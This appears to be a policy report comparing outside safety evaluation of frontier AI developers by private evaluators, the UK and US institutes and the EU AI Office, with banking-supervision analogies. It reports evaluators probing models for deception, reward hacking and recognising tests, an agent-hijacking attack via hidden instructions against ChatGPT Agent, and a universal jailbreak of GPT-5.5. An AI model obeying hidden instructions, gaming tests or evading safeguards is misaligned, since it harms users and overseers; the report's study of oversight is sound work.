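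Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training, to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. For example, if models can easily recognise OpenAI's deception questions as tests, Transluce could point out that a good score means little. In 2027 it also plans to examine how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which matters because a company can run excellent tests and then ignore them.

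Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The description fits because Goodfire is there more to help OpenAI improve its models than to judge the company. Public accounts of the other three assessments don't mention access to the models' activations, so the outsiders best placed to look for hidden reasoning may be the ones working mainly for OpenAI.

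### The terms compared

In the table below, "not reported" means that press coverage leaves the term out, although the contract may settle it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | Misaligned behaviour in one training run; monitoring to follow | Alignment evaluations after training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
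| Models | Advanced models; no list reported | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Not reported |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff authorised by OpenAI; others on request | Not reported | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; other contact not reported |
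| Internal messages | Not reported | No Slack access, according to a critic | No Slack access, according to a critic | No Slack access, according to a critic | No Slack access, according to a critic |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks | Not reported |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent evidence | Findings, after redaction | Transluce controls the text | Some findings as work progresses |
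| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including supporting evidence; Apollo Research can explain the effect | Confidential information | OpenAI may request it | Confidential information |

METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allow the most direct comparison because the evaluator is the same. METR can examine Anthropic's risks and practices generally, but at OpenAI it begins with one training run. If it finds a serious fault at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, the difference may only reflect how much less of OpenAI it could examine.

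The Forum's letter calls for several evaluator organisations, and OpenAI does better on this count, having admitted four, while Anthropic has given its highest tier of access to one. The letter also calls for evaluations across a range of risk areas, but OpenAI's four evaluators are beginning with alignment and safeguards. Anthropic has SecureBio looking at biological and chemical weapons, though with much weaker rights. The letter also requires a time limit on redactions, but none of the press accounts mentions one at either company.

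### Does OpenAI offer employee-level access?

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. She also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. An engineer who thought a decision was reckless is more likely to have said so in a message than in the official documents that record the decision.

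Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, made a similar criticism. He was one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, all of whom worried that the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have employee-level access and are not simply hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows how it deals with outside investigators.

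OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can obtain statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The reply, as reported, did not address Slack.

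The critics are right that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's own risk staff can presumably message a colleague without asking permission, which Apollo Research cannot do. They can presumably also follow a clue from one training run to another, which Apollo's agreed scope may prevent. The lack of an official standard is a poor excuse, because the Forum had published a detailed benchmark two months earlier. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the choice of evaluators, agrees with the critics and notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise. The programme plausibly meets the Accord, which requires far less than Altman promised.

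The narrow scopes are easier to defend than the limits on staff contact. Six people with four months and a clear question may learn more than they would with access to everything and no plan, and OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. Some of the restrictions also protect secrets that could help a competitor, but a list of approved contacts is a clumsy way to do that when the evaluators are already allowed to read source code and training data. Confidentiality agreements would protect many of the same secrets without discouraging employees from raising concerns.

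The gap between the two companies may be smaller than their announcements suggest. Apollo Research had the right to explain its restrictions and did so in detail, while most of what is known about METR's position at Anthropic comes from Anthropic. METR had not commented when Reuters reported the arrangement. Its first reports from inside the company should show whether staff talk to it as freely as Anthropic intends and how often its requests are refused.

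Evaluators have also accepted less than they asked for. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity in September. By mid-November, Transluce had agreed to work at OpenAI with access that it says is not comparable to an employee's.

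## What can government evaluation bodies see and demand?

Apollo Research and Transluce had to accept the access OpenAI would give them. A legislature can require a developer to give more, but among the best-known government evaluators, only the European Union's AI Office can rely on such a law. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) need a developer's consent, much as private evaluators do. Both institutions have nevertheless tested unreleased frontier models for years, while the AI Office, whose enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, has worked mainly from documents.

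| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; part of the science and technology department | No statute; part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The AI Act; part of the European Commission |
| Access so far | Unreleased models, some without safeguards; details of how safeguards work | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Documents and written answers; an offer of one OpenAI model |
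| Timing | Before and after release, by agreement | Before and after release, by agreement | Notice of large models, possibly during training; safety reports around release; other documents on request |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small | Over 125 in 2025, across all its duties |
| Budget | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget; a €9 million tender for help with safety testing in 2025 |
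| If a developer refuses | Cannot compel access | Cannot compel access | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The AI Office's staff numbers overstate its evaluation capacity, because many of its people work on other matters, such as copyright and support for European AI companies.

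### How voluntary testing works

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both later dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. By November 2026 the Trump administration had renamed the US institute again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all its known testing took place while it was called CAISI.

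The first American agreements were memorandums of understanding that the US AI Safety Institute reached with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Such memorandums record what each side intends to do and usually can't be enforced in court. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. It would also work with its British counterpart, which had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June and shared the results with it.

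In a typical test, the developer gives the institute an account to query the unreleased model. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to change and when to release the model.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI's agreements then covered every major American frontier developer. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The public knows little about the terms.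 Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

Companies have reasons to take part. They get free help from specialists, and they may hope to persuade governments that compulsory testing is unnecessary. News outlets reported the day before CAISI announced its new agreements that the administration was considering mandatory review of models before release.

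### A flaw in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and a computer on a user's behalf, show how well voluntary testing can work. Early access in July 2025 helped CAISI's staff understand how the system fitted together. They later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's account that September, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computers the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

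The flaws at first looked useless because OpenAI had other protections in place. CAISI got past those protections by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

The British institute was testing a different part of the same product, its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the model without them, and the chain of thought of the model that monitored conversations. This was much more than black-box access, and OpenAI had no legal obligation to provide it.

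However, this case was easy for a voluntary system because CAISI could demonstrate the flaws, the repair was quick, and OpenAI had a strong interest in keeping attackers out of its users' accounts. CAISI also found the flaws after release, so users had already been exposed to them. Acting on a finding that a model needed another month of work would cost a developer far more, and the agreements did not require it to do so.

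### The final safeguards of GPT-5.5

The British institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still released it to the general public in April 2026, relying on safeguards to make it refuse dangerous hacking requests from anyone the company had not vetted.

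The institute also tested those safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole class of requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

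OpenAI had used outside testers, so "only OpenAI's word" is slightly too strong, but the company chose those testers and reported their results itself. Blocking the jailbreaks that testers have already found is also weak evidence that the next one will fail, particularly when the first took six hours to find. Transformer accepts that the final version may have been safe and that OpenAI had further protections, such as monitoring users and banning those who triggered too many alarms.

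The institute needed the right version of the system and enough time to repeat a test it already knew how to run, so deeper access would not have solved this problem. It had no legal right to that version or to the extra time, and OpenAI had no duty to delay the release for a second test. The repair went unverified, but an evaluator with the power to insist on both could have checked it within days.

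The institute could still publish what it found and what it couldn't check, and it could warn ministers. These are useful forms of pressure, but a private evaluator with good publication rights can do much the same.

### The American executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a longer window for testing before release. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could submit models for evaluation. If the government designates a model a "covered frontier model", the developer gives agencies access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

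The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) controls the designation, which depends on how agencies assess a model's hacking abilities using a classified benchmark. A model that raised alarm only for its knowledge of biology might not qualify. Participation is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order expressly bars reading any of its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval.

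Thirty days could be enough to test a model's safeguards, report a flaw and test the repair. But this period comes before the first release to partners, and a developer may keep changing the safeguards until the public launch. The order would therefore have helped with GPT-5.5 only if OpenAI had joined the framework and either kept the tested version or submitted the new one for another check.

The order also lets participating developers work with the government to choose which organisations get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was one such company, as it was suing to overturn the Pentagon's labelling of it as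 a supply chain risk.

### Does the Super Intelligence Force evaluate models?

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence. None of the Force's reported duties involves testing a model or inspecting a developer.

Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that under its charter the Force will review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting breaches and other incidents, then recommend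 improvements that agencies can make with the authority they already have. It has 120 days to report, which puts its findings in early 2027.

The report could still affect evaluation. It is due to cover standards for advanced models, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. Some of the Force's leaders also have powers through their other posts. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents independently of the Force.

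### What the EU can demand

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office can learn of a large model before training has finished. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

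Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission, usually acting through the AI Office, check whether a developer has done this. The Commission starts with Article 91, under which it can request the records that the Act requires a developer to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Before making a request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must give its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

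Suppose the Office asks a developer how it tested whether a model would help with cyberattacks, and the developer replies that it tested thoroughly and found the risk acceptable. If further requests produce nothing more specific, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself on the ground that the information it has obtained is insufficient to assess compliance. The Office must first consult a board of representatives of the member states.

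Article 92 also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. For such an evaluation, the Office does not have to show that documents were insufficient, which could save weeks if a model on the market looked dangerous.

For either kind of evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software use it) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must again give reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines. Article 92 therefore clearly covers black-box access and source code, but it does not name weights, activations or fine-tuning. "Further appropriate technical means" could cover them, though a developer might well dispute that in court. Neither article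 mentions interviewing staff or working in a company's offices, so METR's voluntary arrangement with Anthropic goes further than the text of the law in those respects.

The Commission can carry out the evaluation with its own staff or appoint experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to do it on its behalf. These experts must have the necessary expertise and be independent of AI developers. A specialist who could negotiate only a week of access to a model might then examine it under a legally enforceable request.

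Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe up to €900 million. Developers can be fined for breaking the underlying rules, failing to answer a request for information, or refusing access to a model. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that reduce it. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled.

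These powers are strongest where a company wants to sell to Europeans. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop its developer from using it internally in California. A company that expected trouble could also keep its most advanced model out of Europe, though it would give up a large market.

### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office began with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first of them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely.

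Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It went to unnamed recipients, including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked about the missing summaries and copyright. Arab 48 instead says the 30 or so replies concerned safety and security measures. If Mondaq is right, the safety inquiry may be much smaller than Arab 48's figure suggests.

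The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Developers of general-purpose models probably must reply despite the title, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

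The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in the autumn about their recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. An evaluator embedded in either company would want to answer that last question by studying the models, but the Commission has so far asked the developers.

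By early December, these requests were the only power under Articles 91 to 93 that the Commission was publicly known to have used. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called for the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

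etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that EU officials had no hands-on access to frontier models in May 2026. OpenAI had offered them GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had not yet led to access. The British institute, which has no legal power, had already tested Mythos.

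The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models in May, but it suggests that developers also respond to expertise and trust. An institute that knows how to run a test and keep a model secure is a safer recipient than an agency that has not yet decided which department will hold the account.

The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before it. An employee who knew of a hidden problem could report it directly to the Office, whereas OpenAI's staff cannot easily report one to Apollo Research.

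### The Code of Practice on external evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the AI Act, which does not require outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Meta declined in July 2025, so it must show compliance another way.

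Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, maintain adequate information security, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them enough access, information and time. Under the Code, 20 business days is a sign of adequate time for most evaluations.

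A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk concerned, as one that has already been through the Code's process. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is hard to do without while there are so few evaluators, but it also lets a company that offers evaluators unattractive terms go without outside testing.

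The Code also covers research after release. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including chains of thought and versions with few safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing models or publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing users' data and giving the company time to fix a flaw before they publish.

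The Code's protections help evaluators, who do not have to negotiate each one. The developer still chooses who tests its model before release, and can pay them. If it chose an undemanding firm and gave it a short list of questions, the AI Office would have to detect this from the paperwork. Signatories send the Office a safety report to check around the time of each model's release, but the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

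### What governments add

Governments have information about threats that most private evaluators cannot legally learn. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know which steps people usually fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. An evaluator without it may test the model on the easy steps and raise a false alarm, or overlook an answer that solves a hard one. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and CAISI gets regular feedback from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts it convenes from across the government.

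The NSA's classified benchmark could similarly draw on knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks, but outsiders cannot check it. If the NSA decided that a model fell just below its threshold, other evaluators could not tell whether the threshold was sensible or whether somebody had moved it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter also makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities.

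Legal powers are the other major advantage of government bodies, though a government has to enact them first. A developer that sells in Europe can't dismiss the AI Office the way it can let Apollo Research's contract lapse. These powers can be useful even when unused, since a developer that knows the Office could demand access to a model may offer it voluntarily on reasonable terms.

### Where governments are weaker

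Pay makes recruitment difficult. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, moved across the United States and gave up Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director in April 2026. Few people with his skills would do the same. He lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. A rule against such ties would leave CAISI with very few candidates.

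CAISI also has little money. Its allocation would take seven years to add up to METR's $71 million in new funding commitments, although those commitments may also cover several years. The British institute's budget shows that CAISI's low funding is a choice, since it is about eight times as large even though none of the leading American developers has its headquarters in Britain.

Procedure slows governments down. METR and Redwood published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, but in November the Commission was still questioning developers about the summer's incidents. METR and Redwood had far narrower aims and OpenAI's cooperation, whereas the Commission has to follow procedures that will stand up in court if it imposes a fine. Those procedures protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but a developer can release several new models in the time they take.

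Politics can change a public evaluator's mission. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI was to look for backdoors in foreign models and protect American companies from what the administration considered regulatory overreach abroad. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that CAISI had become industry's point of contact with government, while its predecessor was supposed to work with academics and civil society as well. This role requires CAISI to promote the companies whose models it tests. But Tom's Hardware judged in May 2026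 that CAISI's core work of testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks had largely stayed the same.

Later changes were more serious. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials told AP in November that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports outsiders would struggle to tell whether the center was using its influence to make models safer.

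The British institute also lacks a statute, so a minister could narrow its work without asking Parliament. The AI Office is better protected, since weakening its formal powers would require new European legislation. But the Commission can choose not to use those powers, and it has to weigh enforcement against its relations with Washington, because most of the companies it would fine are American.

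## Would a central body judge developers more consistently?

To give developers with the same fault the same verdict, evaluators have to run the same tests, have the same access and apply the same threshold for concern. A central body may come under political pressure, but it could make all three the same for every developer.

Two evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model even if they differ in only one of three things, which are their access, their test and their standard for judging the results. Suppose they have identical access and agree that a model should not go on sale if it breaks out of a secure test in more than 1 per cent of attempts. If one gives the model an hour per attempt and the other gives it a day, the model may pass one test and fail the other. Evaluators with the same test and threshold can also disagree if only one of them receives the raw chain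 of thought. And two evaluators who watch a model cheat on the same 3 tasks out of 100 may disagree about whether this is a warning or a minor imperfection.

### Equal reports, unequal assurance

Unequal access is easy to overlook because a clean report looks the same however little the evaluator saw. Take two developers, one open and one guarded, that each have a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw. An evaluator sees 90 per cent of the relevant evidence at the open developer and 30 per cent at the guarded one. It detects 60 per cent of the flaws whose evidence it sees, and never raises a false alarm. (These figures are invented.)

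The evaluator's chance of catching a flaw is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, at the open developer, and 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, at the guarded one. A clean report means either that there was no flaw or that the evaluator missed it. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is therefore:

- open developer: (0.2 × 0.46) / (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8) ≈ 10 per cent
- guarded developer: (0.2 × 0.82) / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8) ≈ 17 per cent

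The same evaluator could publish the same sentence about both companies, but at the guarded developer the report lowers the estimated risk only from 20 per cent to 17 per cent.

Unequal access also rewards secrecy. The evaluator will report a serious flaw at the open developer about 11 per cent of the time and at the guarded one about 4 per cent of the time, so the open developer will look nearly three times as risky although the two are equally risky. If customers and journalists react to the findings without asking how much the evaluator saw, a developer benefits from refusing access. A central body that could insist on equal access would remove this benefit, whereas a private evaluator can only publish how much it saw and hope that readers take this into account.

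### How much do results vary between institutes?

Government institutes have run the same tests in parallel to see whether they get the same results. In autumn 2024, three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured an accuracy of 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. The institutes then read one another's code and logs and traced the differences to limits on the model's output length and to the software that extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

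The gap was larger on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The higher score better reflects what the model can do with help, and the lower ones may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. A central body would also have to choose between these approaches, but it would at least apply the same one to every developer.

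Agents make the comparison harder because evaluators also have to build the tools an agent uses and the environment it works in. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes on 12 office tasks involving sensitive information. In one task, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing internal notes about whether to sue that company. The two institutes used the same three models, scenarios, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own testing software. The table shows the percentage of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and safely.

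| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| | B | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| | C | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Written by Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| | B | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| | C | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 percentage points. The sixth, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23 points. With 60 runs at each institute, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although the largest of six gaps is more likely to be big by chance than any single one. Almost all of the gap came from how often the model completed the task, since it behaved safely in at least 98 per cent of runs at both institutes. Ranking the models by how often they completed Singapore's tasks without an error would have put Model B first in Singapore's results and last in Korea's.

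Some differences in method matter much less. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise by the same network that included hacking tests on two open models. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on how often the models succeeded. Making their outputs more random worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

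Repeating a test can also change its result. On one set of 79 hacking tasks, each model attempted every task ten times, and one model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. A central body that relied on a single run of such a test could reach a different judgment the next day, so it would need to repeat the test several times, whatever its legal powers.

### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

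The same exercise showed how hard it can be to agree on a threshold. Human reviewers read records of what agents had done and marked each one as a pass or a fail. They sometimes disagreed about whether a record showed harm. Some felt obliged to choose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. They also disagreed about some of the tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

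AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. In some of these cases, an agent had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human reviewers failed the agent because it had already partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

Narrower criteria seem to help. In the Singapore–Korea test, the judge answered factual questions, such as whether any email contained an API key, rather than deciding whether an agent had disclosed "sensitive information". When people checked the judge's answers, they agreed with it on 99.3 per cent of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6 per cent in Korea's. The two exercises used different tasks and models, so the improvement may not be due to the criteria alone.

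But even factual criteria don't settle every case. One agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing the secrets in them, and it read only the titles. The AI judge gave it credit for safety because the summary contained no secrets, but the human reviewer thought the agent's ability to remove secrets remained untested. It is similarly unclear whether a company deserves credit for safety if it has never had a serious incident because its models have never had much freedom.

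A central body could settle such questions once for everyone. Separate bodies could also agree on the answers, and the network has begun to do this. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to make test settings and scoring criteria comparable. Shared guidance can make tests and thresholds more alike without a new institution, but it can't give an evaluator access that a developer refuses.

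### When supervisors take turns at the same bank

The joint tests measured performance on fairly narrow tasks. Assessing a whole company requires more judgement, and the best evidence on how consistently examiners do this comes from banking. American examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) overall and on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

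Comparing supervisors by their average ratings would be misleading, because banks have some choice of supervisor. Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved to a new supervisor in 2007 because its existing ones were scrutinising it more closely. A lenient supervisor might therefore attract weak banks, and its low average ratings could make it look strict.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) got around this problem by studying a rule from the 1990s under which federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same banks. They usually switched every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. The timetable was fixed in advance, so federal examiners were not sent in because a bank was in trouble, and a bank could not choose the gentler examiner in a bad year. Both kinds of supervisor applied the same rules, so any systematic difference between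 their ratings of the same bank had to come from the supervisors or from how the bank responded to them.

In a 2013 manuscript of the study, which covers 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues report that federal supervisors issued 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors issued 55 per cent of upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades, so the average bank's rating rose and fell depending on which supervisor examined it. A switch from a state to a federal supervisor worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the within-bank standard deviation. The gap was widest in ratings of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

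The leniency seems to have done harm. More banks failed in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. This is a correlation, but an individual bank was also more likely to fail later if its state and federal ratings were far apart.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient because they cared about the local economy, especially unemployment, and because they had less money and expertise. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. A national AI institute whose government wants its own AI companies to grow would have a similar reason to be lenient towards them.

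The study is only a rough guide to supervising AI developers. Its banks were mostly small, and they stayed in the rotation only while their rating was 1 or 2. Bank examiners work from standard accounts that every bank files quarterly, and can learn from a long history of bank failures. Evaluators of frontier developers have no common rating scale and only a handful of companies to compare, far too few to repeat such a study. The study also compares two kinds of supervisor rather than teams within one body, so it can't show whether a central body's inspectors would agree with one another.

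It does show that a shared rulebook is not enough for consistent judgments when supervisors have different aims and resources. If the EU, Britain and the United States all adopted the same evaluation standard, their supervisors could still judge developers differently.

### Who collects the information?

Putting one body in charge of all verdicts should reduce these differences. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, lists common rules and data among the benefits of central supervision, along with fewer chances for banks to play one supervisor off against another. But a central body needs information to judge a company, and it may depend on people closer to the company to collect it.

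*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models a central authority that has power over banks but relies on local supervisors to find out what is happening inside them. If their aims differ, local supervisors know that the central authority may use their findings in ways they dislike, and this affects how hard they look.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how. An inspector inside an AI company expects a month of searching to reveal either a grave flaw, with a probability of 20 per cent, or a moderate one, with a probability of 80 per cent. The inspector thinks stopping a release is worth 10 points if the flaw is grave and −3 points if it is moderate, because stopping would then be an overreaction. If the inspector decides, the search is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, because the inspector can let the moderate flaw pass. If a stricter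 central body decides and would stop the release in both cases, the search is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 points, so the inspector would prefer not to look. If the inspector valued the overreaction at only −1 point, the search would still be worth 1.2 points, so a small disagreement would not prevent the search.

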